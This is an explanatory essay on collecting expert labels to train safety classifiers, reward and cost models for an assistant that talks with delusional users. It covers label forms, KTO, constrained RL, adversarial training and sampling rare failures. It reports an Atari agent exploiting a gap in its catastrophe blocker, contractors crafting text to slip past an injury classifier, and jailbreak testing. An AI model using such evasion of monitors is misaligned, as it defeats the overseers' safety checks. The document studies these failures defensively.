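An ordinary test may not reveal that a model has learned the wrong objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. A test drawn from those situations cannot distinguish the objectives either. In two of the mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained with every method earned high rewards on levels where the intended goal and its substitute coincided. Only levels where the two differed could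 show which one an agent had learned.

### What each form of label conveys

Covering more kinds of cases can exclude unwanted rules. So can getting more information from each case, though this usually takes more of the expert's time.

| Form of label | What the learner gets | Cost to the expert | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or acceptable | Which side of the line the reply is on | Low | How bad the reply is, and why |
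| Graded severity | How bad the reply is | Slightly higher, with grades to keep consistent | Which part is at fault |
| Comparison | Which of two replies is better | Two replies to read | Whether either is acceptable |
| Correction | A better reply to the same message | High | Which of the changes mattered |
| Mark on one step | Where the fault is | Every step needs a verdict | Harm that builds up over several steps |
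| Verdict on a whole conversation | Whether the conversation went wrong | A long read for one label | Which step was at fault |
| "Unsure" | That the expert could not decide | Very low | Whether the case is borderline or lacks context |
| Short reason | A clue to the rule behind the verdict | An extra sentence | Influences the expert has not noticed |

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) compared several of these forms in simulated tasks. A robot could reach its destination but had to learn which side effects people would mind. In one task, breaking a vase was a mild side effect on a carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. The robot could ask a person to approve an action, rank two actions, give a correction or give a demonstration. In some versions the person also said how severe the side effect was.

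Corrections reduced side effects with the fewest queries, but a person had to supervise the robot constantly to give them. Approval needed many more queries, with or without severity labels. Ranking worked better combined with corrections than alone. Anand and Saisubramanian's method switches between forms of feedback based on what the robot has learned from each so far, how much effort each takes and how likely the person is to answer. It did at least as well as the alternatives they tried. The best order for two forms varied by task, which is a reason to choose the form as training proceeds.

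However, a program supplied nearly all the feedback, and the researchers assumed it was always accurate. The robot also treated every action other than the correction as unacceptable. That may be tolerable when a robot can move in only four directions, but a clinician who rewrites a reply has not judged every other possible reply unacceptable. She may also have changed some wording only for style, and the rewrite does not show which changes made the reply safe.

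Severity grades let the company treat a fatal mistake differently from a clumsy one. Without them, Anand and Saisubramanian's robot had to treat every unacceptable action as severe. But people are less consistent when they give numbers than when they choose between two options, according to earlier work cited in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) to support simple safe-or-unsafe labels. A few named grades with examples would probably serve the clinicians better than a score out of 100.

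An "unsure" option lets experts avoid recording a guess as a firm judgement, but its value depends on how the company uses the answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people could call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. The learner was trained on the ties but not on the incomparable pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts "approximately equal" and "unsure" into one category. The company should record these two answers separately, because a clinician who is sure that two replies are equally harmful has given useful information. It should also keep the unsure cases, since discarding them removes the replies near the line between acceptable and undesirable behaviour.

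Sometimes a rule does not apply to the case being labelled. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether photographs of workplaces and roads showed safety rules being "complied" with, "violated" or "not applicable". About 60% of the 15,030 judgements were "not applicable". Without that option, most of those would presumably have been labelled as compliance. Similarly, a classifier can learn little about how to answer a user who has a delusion from a reply to a user who doesn't.

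When a verdict fits two rules equally well, the expert's reason can help show which one applies. If a clinician marks the log reply as bad and adds "helps build the case", the evidence rule becomes much more likely than the instruction rule. But people often misreport why they made a judgement, as the experiment with the stockings showed, so the company should use reasons to suggest rules and then test those rules on further cases. The company can also ask the clinician to underline the offending words, which takes only seconds and doesn't require the clinician to explain what is wrong with them.

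### Behaviour that is bad only as a sequence

The clinicians could label each reply or give one verdict on a whole conversation. A single verdict takes less effort to record, but the learner then has to work out which reply was responsible. Chirra and colleagues study this problem in simulated robots and cars. An evaluator marks a stretch of behaviour as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, so the probability that the whole stretch is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps:

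P(stretch is safe) = P(step 1 is safe) × P(step 2 is safe) × ...

The product of the steps' chances of being safe shrinks quickly as a stretch gets longer. If each step has a 95% chance of being safe, a stretch of 100 steps has less than a 1% chance, and training on such small numbers is unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give each step the label of its stretch and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. An unsafe step always gets the right label, but a harmless step gets conflicting labels, depending on whether the other steps in its stretch are safe.

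For example, suppose the assistant asks about sleep in 60 conversations that the clinicians marked as bad and in 40 that they marked as acceptable. The estimated chance that the question is safe is 40 / (60 + 40) = 0.4. Because this is below one half, the classifier marks the question as unsafe, even though something else was wrong in those 60 conversations. Labelling shorter stretches of conversation reduces the error, but only labelling single steps is guaranteed to remove it.

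The method also assumes that every step is safe or unsafe in itself, which is not always true. If the assistant asks one evening whether the messages came again, a clinician might mark the question as an acceptable follow-up. But once it has asked fourteen evenings in a row, it is effectively keeping the log that the clinicians objected to. No single reply is at fault, so clinicians labelling each reply separately would mark all fourteen as acceptable.

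In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) train a model for such cases. It processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of everything so far. At each step it estimates the probability that the step is safe given that history. It multiplies these estimates to get a prediction for the whole sequence, so training needs only one label per sequence. The model can learn to give the question a high probability of being safe on the first evening and a low one on the fourteenth. *TraCeS* (2025) also addresses how to trace a violation to particular steps from labels on whole sequences.

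Low and Kumar found that the policy needed the summary too, because a policy that saw only the current situation could not fully comply with the learned constraint. An assistant with no record of earlier evenings would have the same difficulty, however well the clinicians labelled those evenings. As in Chirra and colleagues' study, the labels came from a criterion that the researchers had programmed and hidden from the learner, so the experiments don't show how consistently people would judge long sequences.

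If the clinicians know the form of the rule but not its numbers, there is much less to learn. They might agree that the assistant should not ask about the messages too many evenings in a row but not know how many is too many. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) starts with a rule of this kind, with blanks for the numbers. An expert labels whole runs of the system's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and an algorithm searches for the numbers that best fit the labels while the policy trains under the current version of the rule. The resulting policies did about as well as ones that had the correct rule from the start. The company would also end up with a rule that people can read.

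### Training a classifier and choosing its threshold

The most direct use of bad-or-acceptable labels is to train a classifier. Let y be 1 for a reply that a clinician marked as bad and 0 for one marked as acceptable, and let p be the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is bad. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average of

-[y log p + (1 - y) log(1 - p)]

This quantity, the *cross-entropy loss*, is small when p is close to the label and grows without limit as the classifier becomes confidently wrong.

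The company must then decide how high p has to be before it blocks a reply. If it blocks, the expected harm is (1 - p) times the harm of a false positive. If it does not, the expected harm is p times the harm of a false negative. Blocking is therefore better when

p / (1 - p) > harm of a false positive / harm of a false negative

If missing a bad reply does 50 times as much harm as blocking an acceptable one, the company should block a reply whenever the odds that it is bad exceed 1 to 50, which is a probability p of about 2%.

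Before applying that threshold, the company has to divide the classifier's odds by 999, because about half the labelled replies were bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 in real traffic. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the labelled set but only 9 to 999 in real traffic, which is less than a 1% chance. The right cut-off for the classifier's output is about 0.95. This correction works only if the labelled good and bad replies resemble the good and bad replies the assistant really sends, and if the classifier's probabilities were accurate before the correction.

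### Training a reward model on comparisons

A classifier can stop a reply but doesn't train the assistant to write a better one. Christiano and colleagues trained a policy from comparisons, in a loop that language model developers later adopted. For the assistant, a clinician would pick the better of two replies to the same message, and engineers would fit the reward model, r, so that its scores predicted these choices. The engineers would then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant on the scores, and the loop would repeat with new replies.

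The prediction comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) - r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two replies have equal scores, the model predicts that the clinician is equally likely to pick either. If reply a scores 1 point more than reply b, it predicts that the clinician will pick reply a 73% of the time. Training reduces the average of -log σ(r(preferred) - r(other)), which widens the gap between the two scores whenever the prediction was less than certain. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, so that one careless choice could not force the scores far apart.

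"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found them easier than absolute scores in some tasks. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, each a second or two long. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to define. A clinician comparing two short replies would save less time, because she would first have to read the conversation.

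For language models, the reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set it out, training maximises

average r - β × KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

The KL term measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily to penalise the difference. Without it, training could raise the reward at the expense of things the score does not cover, such as grammar. (Hard optimisation against a learned score causes further trouble.)

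### Why a comparison cannot reject both replies

Suppose the clinician has to choose between the reply suggesting a log and the reply recommending a firm to look for listening devices. She considers both unacceptable but picks the log as less harmful. The reward model might learn scores of 2 and 1, or it might learn -3 and -4. Both pairs of scores predict the same 73% chance, because adding any constant c to both leaves the difference unchanged:

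(r(a) + c) - (r(b) + c) = r(a) - r(b)

No number of comparisons can determine the constant added to the scores, so no score marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Christiano and colleagues note that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined", and they shifted the scores to average zero. If clinicians only compare replies to the same message, the constant could differ for each message. The company therefore can't use these scores to block replies, because a score of 2 may be fine in one conversation and harmful in another.

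Finer comparisons still don't show whether a reply is acceptable. Afsharrad and colleagues use answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and their model learns how large a difference in scores corresponds to each answer. On new comparisons, it came within one level of the person's answer about 85% of the time. But "significantly better" describes only the gap between two replies, so both could still be acceptable or both unacceptable. A tie makes their scores equal but doesn't place them above or below a threshold for acceptability.

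Treating the winner of a comparison as acceptable is worse, because the winner may also be unsafe. When both actions in a ranking were unsafe, Anand and Saisubramanian's procedure picked one at random and recorded it as acceptable. In the assistant's case, the suggestion of a log would go into the training data as an example of good practice.

The remedy is to ask for a verdict on each reply as well as a comparison. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a separate *cost model*, which scores harm, on both kinds of answer. Let h be the more harmful reply, l the less harmful one, and c the cost. Let s be 1 for a reply judged unsafe and -1 for one judged safe. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, training reduces the average of

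-log σ(c(h) - c(l)) - log σ(s(h) c(h)) - log σ(s(l) c(l))

The first term is the ordinary comparison. The other two push the cost of an unsafe reply above zero and the cost of a safe one below it, so zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. If the clinician calls both replies unsafe, both costs should end up positive, with the firm's higher than the log's.

### Putting a limit on a learned cost

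A company could subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and train on the result, but then a warm, fluent reply that feeds a delusion might score higher than a safe, plain one. Judgements of helpfulness and safety can be almost unrelated. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgements about language models' answers, helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with safety labels.

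*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps the two apart. It looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is within a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the usual way of solving this, which combines them into one quantity:

average of [r - λ(c - d)]

Here λ is the weight on cost, and it changes during training. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase this quantity, then raises λ if the average cost is above the limit or lowers it if the average is below. It repeats the two steps until the policy stabilizes. Developers have to choose d, but they don't have to decide in advance how much helpfulness one harmful reply is worth.

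Chirra and colleagues used this approach with a cost learned entirely from labels. Their algorithm collects behaviour from the current policy, gets safe-or-unsafe labels on some of it, and trains the step classifier described above. It then assigns each step a cost of 1 if the step's estimated chance of being safe is below one half, and 0 otherwise. In 7 of 11 simulated benchmarks, their agents performed within about 80% of the best agent that knew the true cost.

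The gap was larger in Car Circle, a task where each label covered a whole episode. The agents earned an average reward of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the agent that knew the true cost. Chirra and colleagues found that the learned cost marked too many safe steps as unsafe in this task, and that relaxing the limit improved performance. These errors were on the side of caution. If the labels are correct and there are enough of them, as they assume, a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost.

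A limit on average cost can still allow bad replies to be concentrated in one group of users. If a bad reply has a cost of 1 and any other reply 0, a limit of 0.0005 would halve the assistant's bad replies to 500 a month, but all 500 could go to users who believe they have a divine mission. The problem is worse if costs can be negative, as in *Safe RLHF*, because many very safe replies can then offset a harmful one in the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods have replaced the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs.

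### Training directly on good and bad labels

The company can also train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does this by making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Like a reward model trained on comparisons, the assistant doesn't learn whether either reply was acceptable.

*Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, uses a verdict on each reply instead. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For a reply y to a conversation x, define

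r(x, y) = log [new policy's probability of y / original policy's probability of y]

This is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The reference point z₀ is roughly the average of r over the replies the new policy would give. Each labelled reply then has a value:

- λ_D σ(β(r - z₀)) if it is acceptable
- λ_U σ(β(z₀ - r)) if it is bad

Training increases the average value, so it makes acceptable replies more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the reference point. If the log and the firm are both marked as bad, training makes both less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, and β sets how quickly further changes in a reply's probability stop mattering. KTO is closely related to the classifier. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that when the model being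 trained is a two-way classifier, KTO reduces to something like a cross-entropy loss with unequal weights.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of desirable replies. This is of limited help to the company, which is short of examples of undesirable replies. Raising λ_U would give each undesirable label more weight in training but wouldn't supply the kinds of bad reply that are missing. The tests also measured abilities such as mathematical reasoning and the general quality of answers, not rare safety failures.

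In the main comparison, KTO's data came from splitting each pair into a desirable and an undesirable reply. This worked for general quality, but when both replies are harmful, it labels the less harmful one as desirable. For safety, the company needs clinicians to judge directly whether each reply is acceptable, rather than labels derived from comparisons.

### What to use and what to ask for

Researchers were using all these methods in 2025 and 2026. Afsharrad and colleagues describe training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning as a main approach to training language models after their initial training. *MR-Align* (2025) used KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted KTO to models that don't write one word at a time. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended learned costs to models that handle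 images as well as text. Published research doesn't establish how widely companies use KTO or learned costs in their products.

The company can start labelling before it chooses a training method if it collects verdicts on single replies, which can train a classifier, a cost model or the assistant itself. These verdicts also provide some comparisons, since any acceptable reply is better than any bad reply to the same message, but a comparison alone doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable. The clinicians should therefore mark each reply as bad, acceptable or unsure and underline the words that decided it. They should also judge some conversations as a whole, including several days' worth from the same user. Comparisons are best kept for pairs of acceptable replies, to establish which would help more.

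## Finding the cases to label

A classifier can learn only from the replies that the clinicians read, and they can read very few. Suppose they label 5,000 replies chosen at random from a month's total of one million. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 5 will be bad. The test of the written rule needed about 300 bad replies. To find that many by random sampling, the clinicians would have to read about 300,000 replies, which would take about 10,000 hours.

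Undesirable behaviour can be very rare in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in 0.076% of them.

Random sampling does even worse with rare kinds of bad reply. Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 encourages a user to give up food for a divine mission. The chance that 5,000 random replies include at least one of these is

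1 - (1 - 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The assistant still sends about ten bad replies a month. The clinicians would have to read about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and one example would do little to train a classifier. The company therefore has to search for bad replies, and how it searches determines where the coverage gaps will be.

### Blocking an agent's catastrophic actions

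Bad behaviour is easiest to find while a system is still incompetent. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, took advantage of this with agents learning to play Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without a single catastrophe. They had no formula for catastrophes and defined them as any actions that the human overseer considered unacceptable even at the start of training.

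A person watched every frame as an agent played a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. Each decision whether to block an action became a label. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to avoid false negatives, accepting some false positives, and used it in place of the person for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

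In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The agents mastered both games without a catastrophe, whereas agents with no oversight had more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate them, because the game has many ways to die and the labels did not cover them all.

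The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Penalties without blocking worked less well. An agent that had learned to avoid the zone no longer received the penalty, partly forgot it, and occasionally tried the zone again. The Blocker therefore had to stay on after the agent learned the game.

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time this takes:

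C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the ratio of observations to catastrophes, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to learn from. In Pong, the labelling time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was small because the agent kept making the mistake. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that reliably from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Similarly, if the company spends two minutes checking each reply and one reply in 1,000 is bad, finding 120 bad examples by random sampling takes 4,000 hours. If better training made bad replies ten times rarer, finding them would take 40,000 hours.

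One of their suggestions is to seek out catastrophes, for example with agents that explore aggressively early on. The company could similarly collect replies from an early version of the assistant, which presumably makes more mistakes. But a later version may make different ones.

In Road Runner, agents tend to discover that dying at a precise moment makes them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than they would on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to stop this because the corner looked unlike other positions. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

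This looks like a plain coverage gap, but the researchers went back to the 20,000 labelled frames and found mistakes in them. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Checking the existing labels was far cheaper than collecting new ones would have been. (Wrong labels do harm in other ways too.)

### Paying people to find what a classifier misses

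In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, paid people to look for a classifier's failures. A language model added one sentence to each three-sentence extract from fan fiction, and the classifier had to reject any addition that introduced a physical injury.

The team chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them, but the labellers still needed a definition. A continuation counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury was worse than the extract had suggested. The injury had to have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. A separate document covered edge cases, and the team checked new labellers against its own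 verdicts on ten examples. The clinicians' task is harder because they have no such definition to give anyone.

Only 2.4% of ordinary continuations contained an injury. To find more, the researchers wrote keyword rules. For example, "sliced" was a strong sign of injury if a weapon such as a sword appeared nearby and no food such as bread did. These rules helped raise the share of injuries to 10% in the initial training set of 166,210 examples.

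The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds, adding what it found to the training data each time:

| Source of new examples | Number used in training | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrasing the contractors' examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors rewriting with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors were supposed to submit only examples that described an injury and that the classifier passed, but labellers found no clear injury in many of the submissions. If the company runs a search like this, it should not assume that every reply the searchers submit is bad.

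The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 ordinary continuations. It used a very low threshold, which also rejected about 25% of harmless continuations. The classifier from before the attacks also missed 2, at about the same false-positive rate, so the attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary text. But they made failures harder for contractors to find. The average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

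A 25% false-positive rate did little harm here, because the generator could try another sentence, and people rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. But for a few extracts, some of which already mentioned blood or a death, the classifier rejected all 100 attempts. An assistant with a similar filter could also try again, but the filter might reject every reply in the conversations where the user is most distressed.

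The doubled search times depend on who was searching, and they don't rule out a blatant fault that someone else could find. Most failures the contractors found involved indirect injuries, such as a remark implying that someone had died in the past. But after about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers got the classifier to accept a sentence that begins "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and goes on to discuss camouflaged ships.

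In training, labellers could also answer "unsure", and Ziegler and colleagues counted those examples as injurious so that the classifier would be cautious. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers of the test set had to choose yes or no, and they marked many borderline adversarial examples as injurious. A careful labeller might have left some of these "failures" undecided. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. The clinicians should have the same options in testing as in training. They should also expect more borderline cases as the search succeeds, because the easier failures disappear first.

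### What recent safety classifiers report

Search effort has since become a standard measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems for stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. For each system, it reports the mean number of hours testers needed to find a high-risk vulnerability, the number of such vulnerabilities per thousand test queries, and the share of real traffic refused in the first week. These figures don't measure the share of harmful exchanges in ordinary traffic that got through, because that would require labels on the traffic that the classifier passed.

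In October 2025, OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 mental-health conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong. It scored the model as 92% compliant with its standards, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Results from balanced test sets need even more care. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise delusion-related language, using equal numbers of Reddit posts from two groups of forums. On held-out posts, it caught 88% of the delusion-related ones (its *recall*), and 94% of the posts it flagged were delusion-related (its *precision*). With equal numbers of each, this means it flagged about 5.6% of the other posts. A classifier with the same error rates on the assistant's replies would catch 880 of the 1,000 bad ones each month but also flag about 56,000 acceptable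 ones, so its precision would be only about 1.5%.

Recent systems still have coverage gaps. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built a layer that corrects an existing safety classifier's verdicts to fit its operator's policy. They left ten categories of harm out of the layer's training, then introduced each one into the traffic. The system missed 10.5% to 40.9% of the harmful items, depending on the category.

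### When unlabelled replies count as acceptable

Suppose the clinicians have found 200 of the month's 1,000 bad replies. The engineers train a classifier to separate these 200 from all other replies, which treats the remaining 800 bad replies as acceptable. The classifier then learns to predict whether a reply has been labelled bad rather than whether it is bad.

Learning from data of this kind is called *positive-unlabelled learning*. "Positive" means a member of the class being sought, here a bad reply. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a simple correction. Let y be 1 if reply x is bad, and let s be 1 if it has a label. If every bad reply has the same chance c of getting a label, and no acceptable reply ever gets one, then

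P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

Dividing the classifier's output by c therefore gives the probability that the reply is bad. In the example, c is 200 / 1,000 = 0.2, so an output of 0.15 means a 75% chance. An accurate classifier trained this way never gives an output above 0.2, so a company that blocked replies only above 0.5 would block nothing. The scores still rank the replies correctly, so the company can use them to decide which replies the clinicians should read next.

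In practice the company wouldn't know c, because it wouldn't know how many bad replies there were. Elkan and Noto estimate c as the classifier's average output on labelled bad replies held out of training. If those replies are unmistakably bad, each should get an output of about c. In a simulation where 20% of the positive examples had labels, just 20 labelled examples gave an estimate of 0.1928.

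They also show how to retrain the classifier so that it no longer treats unlabelled examples as certainly acceptable. If g is the first classifier's output for an unlabelled reply, the chance that the reply is bad is

w = [(1 - c) / c] × [g / (1 - g)]

For an output of 0.15, this is 4 × 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.71. The engineers would include the reply twice, once as a bad example with weight 0.71 and once as an acceptable one with weight 0.29.

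All this assumes that every bad reply is equally likely to be labelled, which Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random". The clinicians' labels would almost certainly violate this assumption. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 bad replies concern persecution and 500 concern divine missions, and the clinicians have labelled 200 of the first group (40%) but only 5 of the second (1%). An accurate classifier's average output on the labelled replies is about 0.39, which the company takes as c. A reply about a divine mission that is certainly bad gets an output of 0.01. The correction raises this only to 0.01 / 0.39, or 2.6%, so it does almost nothing in the coverage gap, where the company needs it most.

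Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that most data of this kind is biased in which cases get labelled, for instance because people label the more obvious ones. They found that allowing for a possible bias improved classifiers even when nobody knew how the labels had come about. Among later papers, *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) concerns testing the assumption, and *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* replaces it with a less restrictive one. Every method still has to assume something about which bad cases go unlabelled.

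The company can avoid much of this difficulty by having clinicians also label the many acceptable replies they read while searching for bad ones. The data will then distinguish a reply that a clinician found acceptable from one that nobody has read.

### Reviewing only flagged replies

Conversations in which users complain are easy to find, but sending the clinicians only those would miss most failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model classified 62,557 of them as having gone wrong in some way. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were plainly visible, and 9% were mixed. Newer models answering a sample of the same questions failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible.

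Many of these conversations had only one message and one reply, so the user had little chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. A company that relied on complaints would still miss half the failures there.

The problem is worse for delusions, because a user may be grateful for the harmful reply. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs. Someone who thinks the neighbours are sending messages through the radiators may well like a reply that suggests keeping a log of them. If the clinicians read only the replies that users disliked, harmful replies of this kind would make up a smaller share of what they read than of all traffic.

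If the clinicians review the replies that the classifier blocked, they can find false positives but not false negatives, since those went through to the user. Sandoval and Topcu note that harm slipping past a classifier also leaves its block rate unchanged, so a steady block rate doesn't show that the classifier is catching the harm. Retraining on the clinicians' corrections would tend to make the classifier more lenient with each round, because every correction changes a "bad" to an "acceptable". Nobody would see what it had started to let through.

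### Labels that age

Correct labels on old replies stay correct unless the clinicians change their standard, but those replies resemble the new ones less and less as the assistant changes. After training on the clinicians' labels, the assistant may stop suggesting logs and start offering to draft a letter to the neighbours. The labels then cover a fault that has nearly disappeared but not the one that replaced it. In Road Runner, the agent took 16 million frames to find the corner of the screen, long after the person had stopped watching. Users change too, for example when a news story gives them a new theory about who is watching them.

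Sandoval and Topcu tested a way to notice such changes without labels. Their correcting layer uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. It monitors passed and blocked items separately and raises an alarm if low-confidence verdicts become more common. It detected all ten new categories of harm. Fresh labels then restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 trials, within a fixed labelling budget and without retraining the underlying classifier.

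However, in the median trial the alarm sounded only once the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic, which for the company would be 115,000 replies a month. The alarm could detect a sudden surge in a new kind of conversation, but a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies would never set it off. A language model also supplied the labels for the repair, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly clinicians could supply them.

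The company should therefore record which version of the assistant wrote each labelled reply, and label some new replies after every update. If the classifier does noticeably worse on these than on older ones, the older labelled replies no longer represent what the assistant writes.

### Random, uncertain and adversarial selection

The clinicians could spend their 5,000 labels in several ways:

| Method | Which replies the clinicians read | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
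|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any reply, with equal probability | Common faults and typical acceptable replies | Rare faults |
| Screening | Replies on risky topics, or ones that a cheap model picks out | Many bad replies of known kinds | Whatever the screen discards |
| Uncertainty-based | Replies near the classifier's threshold, or on which several classifiers disagree | Cases that show where the line lies | Bad replies that the classifiers confidently pass |
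| Adversarial | Replies that people elicit or write to get past the classifier | Confident mistakes, including rare ones | Faults that the searchers don't think of |

Screening is the quickest way to collect the first few hundred bad replies. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. They also used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one rated the rest, and it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. Suppose the company's screen kept 90% of the bad replies and 2% of the acceptable ones. About 20,900 replies would remain, 900 of them bad. Labelling 5,000 of these at random would find about 215 bad replies, compared with 5 without the screen.

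The other 100 bad replies would be in the discarded pile, and most of them might be of one kind. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with experts on case notes about homeless clients. The experts found major milestones towards housing in 4.6% of the notes, but the model found them in only about 1%. After training on the experts' labels, the model found them at the same rate as the experts. A screen without such training could miss most of a rare category, so the clinicians should read some of what it discards.

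The company could also look for cases outside its own traffic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. Its labels agreed with the researchers' almost as well as the researchers agreed with one another (0.566 against 0.613 on similar chance-corrected scales). Logs like these can supply examples of bad replies, since they contain many replies to delusional users, some of them harmful. But they can't show how common each kind of bad reply is, because they come from a few volunteers using other companies' products and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion.

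If a search of this kind takes the bad replies from conversations about delusions and the acceptable ones from ordinary traffic, the classifier could separate them by topic and learn to block every reply to a delusional user. The clinicians therefore need to label acceptable replies from the same conversations as the bad ones. The question about sleep is a much more useful example of an acceptable reply than a recipe.

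Once there is a classifier, the usual way to choose the next cases to label is *active learning*, which picks those with the least certain predictions. For blocking, the most informative replies are those that score near the threshold, which is not usually a probability of one half. The engineers can also train several classifiers on the same labels and pick the replies that those classifiers label differently. For example, a classifier that had learned the evidence rule and one that had learned the instruction rule would label the suggestion to ring a crisis line differently, so the clinicians should label that reply next.

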